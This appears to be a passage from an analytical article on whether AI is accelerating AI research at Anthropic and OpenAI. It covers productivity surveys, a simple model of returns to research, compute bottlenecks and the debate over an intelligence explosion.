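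Staff estimates were the least useful evidence. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and individual productivity is different from the company's overall speed. In a broader survey by METR (2026), people said AI had made them three times as fast at the median but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

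On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the company's threshold. The next day, it said in a stock-market filing that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall progress and on what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The company has therefore not claimed to have measured a sustained doubling caused by AI.

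### When a speed-up sustains itself

A research programme can go twice as fast and then slow down again. Whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how much extra progress comes from extra research. Let A be the level of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, in proportion to A. If a one per cent increase in research effort adds r per cent to the flow of improvements, then:

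flow of improvements ∝ A^r

rate of progress = flow / A ∝ A^(r−1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by A turns the flow into a percentage rate. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r must exceed 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81 if r is 0.7, and by 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 if r is 1.4. Small differences at each doubling compound, so progress over time can look very different. The last column of this table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

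| r | Rate of progress after each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 0.81 | About 30 years |
| 1 | Unchanged | 10 years |
| 1.4 | × 1.32 | Just under 4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 1.4, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model reaches infinity after about four years and two months. Solomonoff's equations also reached infinity in a finite time, and in both cases this means only that the model stops applying at some point.

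We can't infer which row we are in from METR's result, because research effort can rise sharply while AI is taking over work from people, whatever the value of r. Even if r is 0.7, a company that multiplies its effort by 2.7 doubles its flow of improvements, because 2.7^0.7 ≈ 2. Once AI does all of the work, that source of growth is gone, and with r at 0.7 each doubling then takes longer than the last.

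Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One test of that assumption is whether the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over most of the tasks it can do. The evidence so far covers only one year, when AI's share of the work was still growing quickly.

### Whether chips are the limit

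The table assumes that research needs only thinking, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and experiments each count for half of research effort, so that effort is proportional to √(A × C), where C is the number of chips. If C stays fixed, effort grows only as A^0.5. With r at 1.4, the flow of improvements is then:

(A^0.5)^1.4 = A^0.7

So if nobody adds chips, the 1.4 that seemed to imply explosive growth falls to 0.7, which implies declining growth. The limit is even stricter if more thinking can't replace experiments at all, a possibility Whitfill and Wu raise, because effort then stops growing once all the chips are in use.

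Better software can weaken this limit. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind, and C in effect grows along with A. This helps most with small experiments, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a company aiming for larger models has to run larger experiments too. So it is unclear how much of the limit better software removes.

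OpenAI has some indirect evidence that its researchers are short of chips. It asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40 per cent of their team's staff and 30 per cent of its computing power. This suggests that they value a given percentage of compute more than the same percentage of staff, though the choices were hypothetical.

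A better indication comes from August, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by using more chips for other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which shows that chips were scarce but not how much faster research would go with more of them.

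The result depends heavily on the share of research spending that goes to compute, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published in its reports on acceleration. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the review. Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public report.

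### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who later created the first ARC benchmark, made a general case against Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Good had imagined a single machine that designs a better one. Chollet objected that no individual person could design a machine smarter than themselves. He argued that such inventions take a civilisation many generations, and depend on tools, books and institutions that no one brain contains. Making one brain smarter would therefore change little, because the rest of the system would still limit the speed of progress.

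Chollet's other main point was that science already improves itself. It produces better instruments, computers and means of communication, which scientists use to do more science. The number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly linear, because discoveries get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate.

The first objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017. AI companies' agents already work in large numbers, with the same tools, chips and colleagues as human researchers, rather than as an isolated machine. The second objection, that returns to research are low, is still serious. But the growth of science depended on how many people became scientists, which earlier discoveries affected only slowly. A company with better AI can run thousands of copies of it the same day, if it has the chips. Whether progress looks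 linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch's index can rise by the same number of points every year while METR's time horizons keep doubling.

A more recent criticism is that the intelligence explosion should be visible by now. In September, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*. The November figures are evidence against this because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated.

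Naam's question is harder to answer for OpenAI's overall progress. According to iXBT, OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17 per cent higher, and OpenAI notes that its models score higher on its own version. OpenAI's researchers used 11 times as much agent time in October as in May, but the index shows no comparable change.

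There are good reasons to expect a delay. Work done in October can affect only models that come out later, and OpenAI paused some of its training during the summer. Agents may also have spent much of that time on safety, since documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. But both companies use strong coding agents heavily, so if AI's help with research were the main cause of Anthropic's 90 per cent, OpenAI's figure would probably be higher than 17 per cent. Anthropic's catching up, unreleased models or differences between the two indexes could explain the gap, but outsiders don't have the data to tell which.

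Some people who do have such data are worried. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote a September paper with more than 20 authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Extrapolating task length assumes that agents will keep getting better at longer projects at the recent rate, including at choosing research directions, which OpenAI's researchers still do themselves. It also does not show how much each automated project would contribute to the next model, which is what r measures.
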